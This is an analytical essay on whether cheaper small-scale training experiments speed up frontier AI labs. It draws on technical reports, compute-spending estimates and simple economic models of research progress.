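# How efficiency research on small AI models can speed up frontier labs by making experiments cheaper

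## How small training runs feed the largest models

Efficiency researchers in artificial intelligence look for ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing. Some of the resulting techniques help only small models. They may still be useful to the companies that build the largest models, because those companies train many small models first to work out how to build a large one. If the small models become cheaper to train, a company can test more ideas on the same budget. Some of those ideas may end up in its largest model, even though the efficiency technique itself is not used there.

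A large language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts text better. Developers track its average prediction error, called the loss. The main expense is compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes about a hundred times as much compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and frontier scale is the amount of compute used to train one.

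### From an idea to the final run

Developers have to experiment because reasoning alone is a poor guide to which ideas will work, but nobody can afford to try every idea at frontier scale. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open AI models, trained a 3-billion-parameter model called SmolLM3. It reports that training on a vast archive of scientific papers does not make models stronger in practice and can make small ones worse, although one would expect the papers to help.

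Many of these experiments are ablations, which are training runs that change or remove one component and hold everything else fixed to measure what that component contributes. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. This took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 300 chip-hours. The main SmolLM3 run took 276,480 chip-hours, as much as about 900 such ablations. Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations, some larger than the standard one.

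A hyperparameter sweep is a set of runs that tries different values of a setting such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. A proxy run is a small training run that a developer uses to predict or choose something about a larger one. Hugging Face cites Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. K2 is a "mixture of experts", meaning only some of its parameters (32 billion) are active for any given token, and these largely determine how much compute it uses. Its developers ran some of their ablations on a model with 0.5 billion active parameters.

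Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in more detail how ideas move from small models to large ones. Before training Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, Reflection's engineers set up a "ladder" of smaller models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. They required every change to the pretraining recipe, including the data mixture and the number format, to be tested on this ladder. They accepted a change if it reliably saved compute from rung to rung without harming stability or later evaluations. Periodically, they trained the next-largest rung with many proposed changes at once and made the result the new baseline if it matched the projection. They also used sweeps on the lower rungs to derive a formula for the learning rate of larger models. In the final training run, which produced the released model, pretraining alone took just under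 four weeks on 6,144 chips.

Larger companies work similarly. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and judged the new recipe by fitting a curve to results from a series of small models. By Meta's own measure, the recipe matches the capability of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark is itself a small model, which Meta used to validate the architecture and training regime before building larger ones.

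Some tests are large. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had "a number of very large de-risking runs", according to interview excerpts in the web notes *GPT 4.5*. A near-frontier experiment is one that uses a substantial fraction of the compute of a frontier training run. Research compute includes small runs, near-frontier experiments, synthetic data generation and the final training run, but not the compute used to serve users.

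### Measuring a saving that depends on size

Researchers usually measure a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training. The same procedure works for techniques used during training. Researchers train a model with the technique, then estimate how much compute a model without it would need to match its performance. If the model without it would need five times as much, the gain is 5.

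A single number will do only if the gain is the same at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches the same level with C/f(C). Suppose the old method needs 10^18 operations for a certain loss and the new one needs half of that. Then f(10^18) = 2. Suppose that for a much better model the old method needs 10^21 operations and the new one 8 × 10^20. Then f(10^21) = 1.25. If the two methods need the same compute at 10^26 operations, f(10^26) = 1. (Reflection AI uses the same ratio but files it under the compute spent with the change, so it would record the first of these results as a gain of 2 at 5 × 10^17.)

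To get such a number from real runs, Reflection's engineers fit a curve to the baseline models on the ladder, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute in operations, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, a is a positive constant and b is a negative exponent. When a changed model reaches loss L, they use the curve to calculate how many operations the baseline would have needed, ((L − c)/a)^(1/b), and divide that by the number the changed model used. The result is the gain. Small runs have to measure loss precisely, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. With an exponent of −0.1, chosen for illustration, a change that lowers L − c by 5% gives a compute gain of 0.95^(−10), or about 1.67 times. Reflection treats gains below 5% in compute as noise, and at the same exponent that threshold corresponds to a difference of half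 a percent in L − c.

Efficiency gains can grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at one loss level and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. A technique that helps only at small scale has a gain, f, above 1 for small models and about 1 at frontier scale. Forecasts tend to omit such techniques. Forecasters often summarize progress as "effective compute", which Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in the field, defines as the gain multiplied by the training compute. A single figure cannot represent a gain of 2 at one size and 1 at another. The documentation of *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses effective compute, mentions this limitation.

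### The argument

The case for an effect on frontier labs has no single canonical statement. Assembled from parts that different people have put forward, it has four premises:

1. A frontier lab chooses much of the design of its largest model with many small training runs.
2. A technique with f = 2 at 100 million parameters and f = 1 at frontier scale halves the cost of those runs.
3. The lab spends the saving on more tests.
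4. Some of the extra tests find improvements that do work at frontier scale.

If all four hold, the lab's largest model gets better, or arrives sooner, even though it doesn't use the technique. The direct benefit of a technique is what a lab gains by using it in its largest model, which here is zero. The indirect benefit is what the lab gains from cheaper or faster experiments. A largest-scale test, meaning any test that judges a technique only by its gains at frontier scale, would miss the indirect benefit.

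Suppose a lab can afford 1,000 small runs, and one in 50 yields a change that still works at frontier scale, for a total of 20 changes. If each run cost half as much, the lab could afford 2,000 runs and would find 40 changes if the additional ideas were as good as the first thousand. They probably won't be, because researchers test the most promising ideas first. If only one in 100 of the additional ideas succeeds, the lab finds 30 changes in total, which is still 50% more than before.

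The example of 100 million parameters is too favorable to the argument, though. Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, so a technique that stopped working at 100 million would be close to useless on its ladder. The gain would have to last up to about a billion parameters to matter there. The compute needed for the higher rungs is another problem. For any one ablation, Reflection trains every rung on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A run at 6 billion parameters takes about 400 times the compute of a run at 300 million. A lab that took every idea to the top of such a ladder would use nearly all its experiment compute on the upper rungs, and halving the compute for the lowest one would barely reduce the total.

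The saving is large only if a lab discards most ideas early. Hugging Face advises that a change that hurts at small scale can safely be dropped, while one that helps should be tested for longer. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI quotes this remark to support the view that labs need large experiments. If he is right, doubling the number of small tests also produces more candidates for larger tests, which still cost as much as before.

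### Three kinds of technique, and what the researcher still learns

A cheaper training run is useful only if researchers can draw the same conclusion from it as from the more expensive run. How far they can depends on how the run was made cheaper.

Some techniques make small models learn faster but help less as models grow. Optimizers, the procedures that turn prediction errors into parameter updates, are an example. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that newer optimizers had their largest advantage over the standard one, AdamW, in models of 130 million parameters. The speed-up fell to roughly 1.3 times in somewhat larger models, and for one prominent family of optimizers it was only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A lab could use such an optimizer in its small runs and a different one in the final run, but the data mixture that works best with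 one might not work best with the other. The lab needs the options it tests to rank in the same order in small and large runs. Researchers measure this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly.

Reflection's acceptance rule would keep a fading technique out of the main recipe because the technique's gain does not hold from rung to rung, so the lab would have to maintain a second recipe just for experiments. The lab would also have to be careful with its forecasts. The technique lowers the loss on the bottom rungs but not the top ones, which flattens the fitted curve, so a prediction for the final run made from that curve would be too pessimistic.

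Other techniques are software speed-ups that only small runs can use. Hugging Face's 1-billion-parameter ablation model did not need to be split across chips, whereas developers have to divide a very large model among many chips, which then spend time exchanging data. Software written for the undivided case can speed up small runs even if it is no use for training a frontier model. *Computational Bottlenecks of Training Small-Scale Large Language Models* (Ashkboos, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) examines what slows down the training of models with up to 2 billion parameters, from the type of chip to the batch size (the amount of text per training step). The argument that small-model efficiency research helps frontier labs is strongest when a speed-up leaves the arithmetic unchanged, because the researcher gets the same model and the same loss sooner. The number of operations stays the same,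 so the gain has to be measured in chip-hours or money. Some speed-ups do change the arithmetic, for instance by rounding numbers more coarsely, and the lab then has to check that its comparisons still come out the same way.

Other research improves how labs interpret small runs, which doesn't improve any model by itself. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) showed that ordinary small-scale comparisons of training data are unreliable, since a slight change to the learning rate can change the findings. It proposes training the small proxy models with a tiny learning rate. Reflection's engineers addressed another source of error. Beam's final run repeated much of its data (it went through code 2.3 times on average, for example). A small model trained on fewer tokens would see mostly fresh text, so its results would overstate the value of sources that become less useful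 when repeated. The engineers therefore cut the data available to each small model in proportion to its training tokens, so that the number of passes matched that of the final run.

Neither of these methods has any use in a frontier run, and strictly speaking neither has an f above 1 even for small models. They save compute by letting researchers reach a decision with the same confidence from fewer repeats or smaller models. They are meant to help researchers learn more from each run, whereas an optimizer whose advantage fades with scale may leave them learning less.

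### Who has stated parts of it

Hugging Face links speed to discovery: "The more ablations we can run, the more hypotheses we can test." This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, with no measurement of how quickly the value of extra ablations declines.

In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research focuses on safety research, but he expects that in capabilities research, too, a substantial part of the answer to compute shortages will be to run experiments on small models and extrapolate to bigger ones. He gives the example of an AI doing research that uses a thousand passes through a model to design an experiment that takes a million. It would be worth using ten times as many passes on the design if that produced an equally valuable experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute.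 The total would fall about fiftyfold, from roughly 1,001,000 passes to the equivalent of 20,000. Greenblatt adds that in practice the smaller experiment won't recover the full value of the larger one. As more experiments move to small models, the amount of compute those models need will matter more.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, come closest to arguing that efficiency research speeds up labs by making experiments cheaper. They ask whether AI systems that automate AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. They argue that a fixed stock of chips does not fix the number of experiments, because better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs; if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that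 size. They add that companies could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that growing hardware may have caused much of the past progress in algorithms, because each new scale let researchers find easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. They estimate that each doubling of cumulative research effort currently yields between one and four doublings in the quality of AI software. They lower that estimate to between half a doubling and two doublings if hardware stays constant, a range that includes both accelerating and slowing progress.

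Their reply concerns better algorithms in general. If algorithms improve at all sizes together, experiments should get cheaper at about the same pace as everything else. If researchers can target small-scale efficiency, using techniques that help only at small scale, experiments could get cheaper faster than that. This applies to experiments that train a model from scratch, but much less to experiments on reinforcement learning, in which an already trained model attempts tasks and learns from the results. That stage has become large. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run occupied 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than Beam's pretraining did.

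How much efficiency research on small models speeds up a frontier lab therefore depends largely on how the lab operates. It depends on what share of the lab's research compute goes into training runs small enough to benefit, and on how much faster the lab would find improvements if those runs cost half as much, given that staff, good ideas and near-frontier experiments are also scarce. It also matters whether techniques whose gains shrink with scale still help enough at the sizes labs use, whether findings from small-model projects have turned up in the largest models, and how often the winner among small runs also wins at scale. If small runs often pick the wrong winner, that alone could defeat the argument, because a lab that runs twice as many unreliable tests mostly gets twice as many false leads.

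## What AI companies spend on experiments

Final training runs account for a small part of what AI companies spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they found 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million over twelve months, and 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million. Between 77% and 90% of the money therefore went to things other than the final runs of released models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether most of that paid for small training runs. If it did, a technique that made such runs cheaper would free a great deal of compute.

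### How the estimates work

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on research compute in their filings. The filings did not cover all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai. Because companies pay for a model's development months before releasing it, Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the cost of the final training runs for models released one quarter later.

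They then had to estimate what those final runs cost. They started from the number of operations each run took, using a database of AI models and estimating a range where a developer had disclosed too little. They converted operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that companies use Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, and they assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 operations takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. The same run costs $5.6 million with the least favorable values in both ranges and $1.2 million with the most favorable.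 To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations, drawing different values each time.

A single model can greatly change the result. The estimated cost of the final training run for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and the middle value, $18 million, is about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the final-run share of MiniMax's spending from 22.6% to 12.2%. The lower figure understates the share for the remaining models, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

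The spending totals have problems too. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from other companies, not hardware it owns. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the total for the six months before. When spending grows that fast, assuming a lag of two quarters instead of one could change the share considerably. The same breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million for nine months of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's nearly identical figure for twelve months.

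OpenAI has made no such filing, so Epoch AI estimated the $5 billion from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", an accounting charge that spreads a cost over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes the actual spending $2 billion. If it was spread over four years, the actual spending would be $4 billion, and the share of final runs would fall from 9.6% to about 7%. The cost of GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, which would cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion at the prices above.

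None of this changes the main finding, because the final-run share at any of the three companies would still be a minority even if it were half or double the published figure.

### What else is in the total

The remaining 77% to 90% is a poor measure of spending on small experiments, though. It includes synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. It also includes the large "derisking" runs that OpenAI did to prepare for its final runs. A technique that works only in small models would not make those runs cheaper.

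Experiments also account for a larger share of spending than of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between runs or while engineers look for bugs. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilization and everything else 15%, final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 17.5% of the operations. Spending is the more relevant measure for a lab's budget, since the lab pays for idle chips as well. But a better optimizer doesn't reduce idle time, so it can't save all of the money spent on small experiments.

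More recent figures show that total spending is growing fast, but they don't include a new estimate of the share that goes to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025. If GPT-5's final run did take less compute than GPT-4.5's while research spending nearly doubled, OpenAI's final-run share probably did not rise that year. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before.

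### Developers who publish their experiment costs

Developers often report the cost of a model as a single dollar figure. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), cites the $5.576 million reported for DeepSeek V3 as an example. A few developers, including Ai2, have also published what they spent before the final training run.

Hugging Face used 115,200 chip-hours for ablations on SmolLM3 and 276,480 for the main pretraining run. Debugging and a restart took another 46,080. Ablations made up 26% of the total and the main run 63%, which is a much larger share for the main run than at the three companies above. SmolLM3 had a modest aim and started from a recipe that had worked for its predecessor.

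Even here, the smallest runs probably did not use most of the ablation compute. A hundred of the standard 1-billion-parameter ablations would have taken about 30,000 chip-hours. Hugging Face also ran ablations that trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and each would have taken about 2,500 chip-hours at the main run's speed. Unless the team ran several hundred ablations, these larger ones must account for most of the 115,200 chip-hours spent on ablations.

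Ai2 has published something rarer, a breakdown by model size. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, counted 813 development runs behind a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. These runs took 680,000 chip-hours out of 1.65 million in total. How much of that a small-scale-only technique could have touched depends on the size at which its gain disappears:

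| Gain lasts up to | Development chip-hours affected | Share of development | Share of all chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| just under 1 billion parameters | 29,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 billion active parameters | 220,000 | 32% | 13% |
| 7 billion | 489,000 | 72% | 30% |
| 13 billion | 680,000 | 100% | 41% |

The table may overstate the technique's benefit. The average development run at 7 billion parameters took only about 700 chip-hours, enough for perhaps 18 billion tokens at the speed Ai2 later reached with a model of that size. Some of Ai2's experiments tested recipes for "mid-training", a later stage in which developers continue training an existing model on selected data. A method that helps small models learn quickly from scratch may do little for such runs.

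Ai2's experiments have since grown much faster than its final runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, took 8.34 million chip-hours, 82.2% of them for development. It compares this share with about 50% for the earlier series, but the increase is larger than that, because the 2025 paper put development at about half the footprint of the final runs, or a third of the combined energy. The 82.2% excludes another 4.9 million hours, on a different type of chip, used for synthetic data. It fits the range for the three companies well and is more reliable in one way, since Ai2 measured its own chip-hours rather than inferring them from accounts.

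Ai2 broke down the Olmo 3 total by training stage but not by run size. Pretraining experiments used 2.8 million chip-hours, a third of the total. Experiments on mid-training and data mixtures used another 2.4 million, or 29%. Most of the remaining development chip-hours went to reinforcement learning.

The most detailed record comes from Kyutai, a French lab that gave outside researchers its logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that final training used less than 4% of the compute. Design and tuning used 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and the ablations and safety analyses for the published paper 11%. Kyutai experimented more on newer components. The main speech model took about 40 times as much compute in total as its final training did, while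 the fairly standard language model underneath it took only about 6.5 times as much.

The logs also show that 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute, so the average run in that group used about fifty times as much as the average run outside it. If a new technique had halved the compute needed for the other 87% of runs, Kyutai would have saved less than 6% of its total compute.

Experiments on very small models are an extreme case of many runs costing little. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters. Training one model of that size takes less than an hour on one chip. They needed 256 combinations of settings at each size to fit an accurate curve, but at the smallest size, all 256 runs cost less than a single standard ablation for SmolLM3. A lab could do a lot of useful work at that size for a tiny share of its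 budget, so making the work cheaper would save almost nothing.

### Reinforcement learning leaves less room for tiny runs

Reinforcement learning took about 17% of the compute for Olmo 3, and over 90% of that went to development. Researchers cannot easily move this work to tiny models, because a model learns from its successes and must be capable enough to succeed sometimes. According to an estimate in an appendix on post-training costs from the publisher Manning, developing a recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. The appendix uses the example of Tülu 3, an Ai2 project whose team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models with 7 billion parameters. Those models are small compared with frontier models, but much larger than the ones helped by many techniques that only work at small scale.

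The work is also different because much of it is generating text. The reasoning versions of Olmo 3 generated an average of more than 10,000 tokens per attempt. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips doing the training stood idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for text. A better optimizer would have done little to shorten that wait. Research on training small models efficiently does not usually focus on faster text generation, which would have shortened it.

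Epoch AI notes that experiments of this kind cost more on larger models, and that new reasoning methods are easier to scale up on smaller ones. This gives labs a reason to prefer small models for reinforcement learning as well. But Epoch's "smaller" model is the one behind GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time.

### The range the evidence allows

No frontier lab has published how it divides its research compute between small and large runs, and lab researchers' statements about individual projects don't show the overall split. López-Rauhut and colleagues mention that Facebook's AI researchers described the compute used by typical experiments in 2022, but that is too old to be much help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record how they divide their compute among pretraining, experimentation, evaluation and other uses. It describes this as feasible because the companies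 probably track compute closely already. But the proposal puts all experimentation in a single category, so a company could adopt it in full without revealing the size of its experiments.

Small runs could account for up to 90% of research compute at OpenAI, but only if OpenAI used none of it for synthetic data or derisking runs. Olmo 3's chip-hours suggest a more realistic upper limit of about 62%, the share that went to experiments on pretraining, mid-training and data mixtures. Small training runs could have reached that share only if all of those experiments had been small. The lower limit is close to zero. Ai2's development runs below 1 billion parameters took 2% of the chip-hours for its earlier series, and the same work would be a smaller fraction at a lab whose other runs are far larger. Developers' published figures are consistent with a share anywhere from about 1% to 60%. Halving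 the compute used by small runs would then free between 0.5% and 30% of a lab's research compute.

The largest labs are probably in the lower part of that range because they have so many chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s in December 2025. If half of them were doing research, they could have completed about 70,000 standard SmolLM3 ablations a day. Using 60% of that capacity for runs of this size would allow more than 40,000 a day, and even 1% would allow about 700. Researchers probably couldn't think of that many experiments worth running, or read the results, unless AI systems did much of the work. Labs also need large experiments to check whether an algorithm scales, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

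A lab with more chips may also use larger models for its "small" runs. If its typical experiment uses a model with 5 billion parameters, such runs could take a third of the budget without the lab launching thousands a day. A technique would then save the lab much only if its advantage lasted up to 5 billion parameters.

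## Estimates of how much cheaper small runs speed up research

Halving the compute that small runs use might free between 0.5% and 30% of a lab's research compute. Progress would speed up by less than that, because research also takes staff and good ideas. Most people who have studied how strongly progress depends on compute did so to forecast what will happen once AI systems do AI research themselves, but their figures also give a rough idea of how much a lab would gain today from small runs that use less compute.

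### A simple model

A short calculation can illustrate the size of the effect, though no lab has published the numbers that would turn it into a real estimate. Let s be the share of a lab's experiment compute that goes to small runs, and let g be the factor by which a new technique makes those runs cheaper. If the lab keeps the same mix of experiments, a set of experiments that used to cost 1 now costs 1 − s + s/g. The same compute therefore pays for M times as many experiments of every size:

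M = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/g)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

Running twice as many experiments won't produce twice as much progress. A common assumption is that the pace of progress is proportional to compute raised to a power e, so multiplying compute by M multiplies the pace by M^e. Doubling compute would double the pace if e were 1 and make no difference if e were 0. Guesses by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research imply that e is about 0.43.

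Suppose small runs take 30 of every 100 units of experiment compute, and a technique halves the compute they need. The same experiments now take 85 units, so the lab can run 1.18 times as many. Since 1.18^0.43 is about 1.07, progress is 7% faster, and a year's progress takes about three and a half weeks less. Of the 15 units saved, about 12 go to larger runs and fewer than 3 to additional small ones.

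If small runs take only 5% of experiment compute, halving the compute they need speeds up progress by about 1%, or four days a year. A lab that spends 30% of its experiment compute on small runs would progress at most 17% faster even if those runs needed no compute. A technique that halved the compute needed for every experiment, large and small, would speed up progress by 35%. It would also reduce the compute needed for the final training run, a benefit not included in the 35%.

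The result depends heavily on both s and e. For a technique that halves the cost of small runs, the gain in pace would be:

| Share of experiment compute in small runs | e = 0.2 | e = 0.43 | e = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 30% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| 60% | 7% | 17% | 26% |
| 100% | 15% | 35% | 57% |

Developers' published figures are consistent with almost any of the first four rows, and the largest labs probably belong in the upper half of the table. The percentages cover only progress in algorithms. Models also improve because companies buy more chips, so overall AI progress would speed up by less. The calculation assumes that researchers learn as much from a cheaper run as from the run it replaces, which may not be true for a technique whose gains change with scale.

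Halving the cost of small runs would be a large gain for a single technique. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. At the small-scale rate, the cost of small runs would take about 20 months to halve. With s = 0.3, a year of such progress would make research less than 5% faster.

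Researchers might beat the rate of 1.5 times a year if they tried. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have improved most at large scale because companies kept buying more compute and had little reason to look for other kinds of improvement. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

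Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much better AI models raise productivity. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since February 2025, which comes to 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but if it is roughly right, the 7% gain from halving the cost of small runs would be about as large as the gain from a minor upgrade to the AI model a lab's researchers use.

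### How strongly progress responds to compute

Two of Greenblatt's guesses imply similar values of e. Drawing partly on answers to poll questions, he estimated that researchers working on AI capabilities would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of their compute, once they had adapted. That implies an e of 0.40, since 10^0.40 is 2.5. In a comment on a post by Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, he estimated that the same human researchers would make progress about 2 times slower with a fifth of the compute, which implies an e of 0.43.

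He arrived at that second figure in two ways. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, a fifth of the compute makes it 2.2 times slower. He also worked backward from survey answers collected for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and got 0.43. The forecast behind that scenario is Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which they acknowledge relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They surveyed eight AI researchers, according to Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), so 0.43 is not precise to two decimal places.

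There are other reasons the number is uncertain. Greenblatt estimated the effect of a lab losing most of its compute, whereas making small runs cheaper is more like gaining a little. His estimate also covered compute in general, not just compute for small runs. A lab that lost 80% of its compute would have to give up many large experiments, which may be worth more per unit of compute than small ones.

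Another way to estimate e is from a lab's budget. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends as efficiently as possible, the responsiveness of its research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the other two-thirds, and 90% of compute is used for work other than final training runs, then experiments take about 0.60 of the budget and staff 0.33. Excluding the final runs, experiments' share is 0.60 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.65.

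The same lab might still have an e of about 0.43. The 0.65 figure describes how research effort responds to compute, but doubling effort may not double progress, because researchers get in each other's way or pursue the same ideas. If doubling both staff and experiments made progress only 1.6 times as fast, e would fall to about 0.44. The agreement with Greenblatt is not strong evidence, since other plausible assumptions give values from 0.3 to 0.65. Labs' budgets also reflect only their beliefs about how best to spend money, which may be mistaken.

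The exponent could rise as AI systems do more of the research. Greenblatt guessed that once AI systems do all of it, a fifth of the compute would make progress about 3.5 times slower, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.78. Much of the increase is because a lab with less compute could also run fewer AI researchers. Reducing the compute that small runs need would help with that only if the lab used the savings to run more AI researchers.

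Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this continues, experiments will use a smaller share of research compute, so making them more efficient will save a smaller fraction of the total. But a lab with more AI researchers than it can supply with experiments would benefit from experiments that need less compute.

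### Near-frontier experiments as a bottleneck

The main objection to expecting cheaper small runs to speed up research much is that labs also need large experiments. If small and near-frontier experiments are complements, meaning more of one is of little use without more of the other, cheaper small runs will soon stop helping.

The formula for M already reflects a strong version of this objection, because it assumes that the lab always needs the same mix of experiments. If s starts at 0.3 and e is 0.43, halving the cost of small runs makes progress 7% faster. A second halving adds 4% and a third adds 2%, because small runs take up less of the budget each time.

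If small experiments could partly replace large ones, the gains would last longer. Suppose the lab can shift between them so easily that it always spends 30% of its experiment compute on small runs, however little compute each one needs. A twofold saving then speeds up progress by 9% instead of 7%, and a tenfold saving by 35% instead of 14%. So the objection has little effect on the value of a single modest improvement, but it matters a lot for a long series of them.

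Davidson discusses a related question, which is whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from rapidly accelerating AI research. He uses a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labor, whether human or AI. Davidson sets α, which determines the relative importance of compute and labor, to 0.5. The parameter ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so α is equivalent to e. When ρ is below 0, compute and labor are complements, so if one stays fixed, adding more of the other can speed up progress only up to a limit.

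Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4. At that value, even infinitely many brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about 6 times faster without more compute. Davidson considers this limit implausibly low. He argues that such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early, none of which has a clear counterpart in a factory. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the limit at 32 times or more.

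For cheaper small runs, though, the value of ρ hardly matters, and what K stands for matters more. If compute and labor start out in balance, 18% more compute speeds up progress by 8.5% when ρ is 0 and by 8.3% when it is −0.4. Compute would have to change far more before either input became a serious bottleneck.

In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson describes a variant in which progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of compute. He counts an experiment as near-frontier if it uses 1% as much compute as training a frontier model. The number a lab can afford is then

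E = 100 × C_t ÷ C_f

where C_t is the lab's total compute and C_f is the compute of its frontier training run. OpenAI's final runs took about 10% of its research compute spending in 2024. If it had spent the full budget on experiments that each cost 1% as much as those final runs together, it could have run about a thousand, or three a day.

More efficient algorithms don't necessarily raise E. If a lab's algorithms become twice as efficient at every scale and it uses the gain to train a better frontier model, a near-frontier experiment takes as much compute as before. A technique that works only at small scale also leaves that amount unchanged, so it helps near-frontier experiments only by freeing compute for them.

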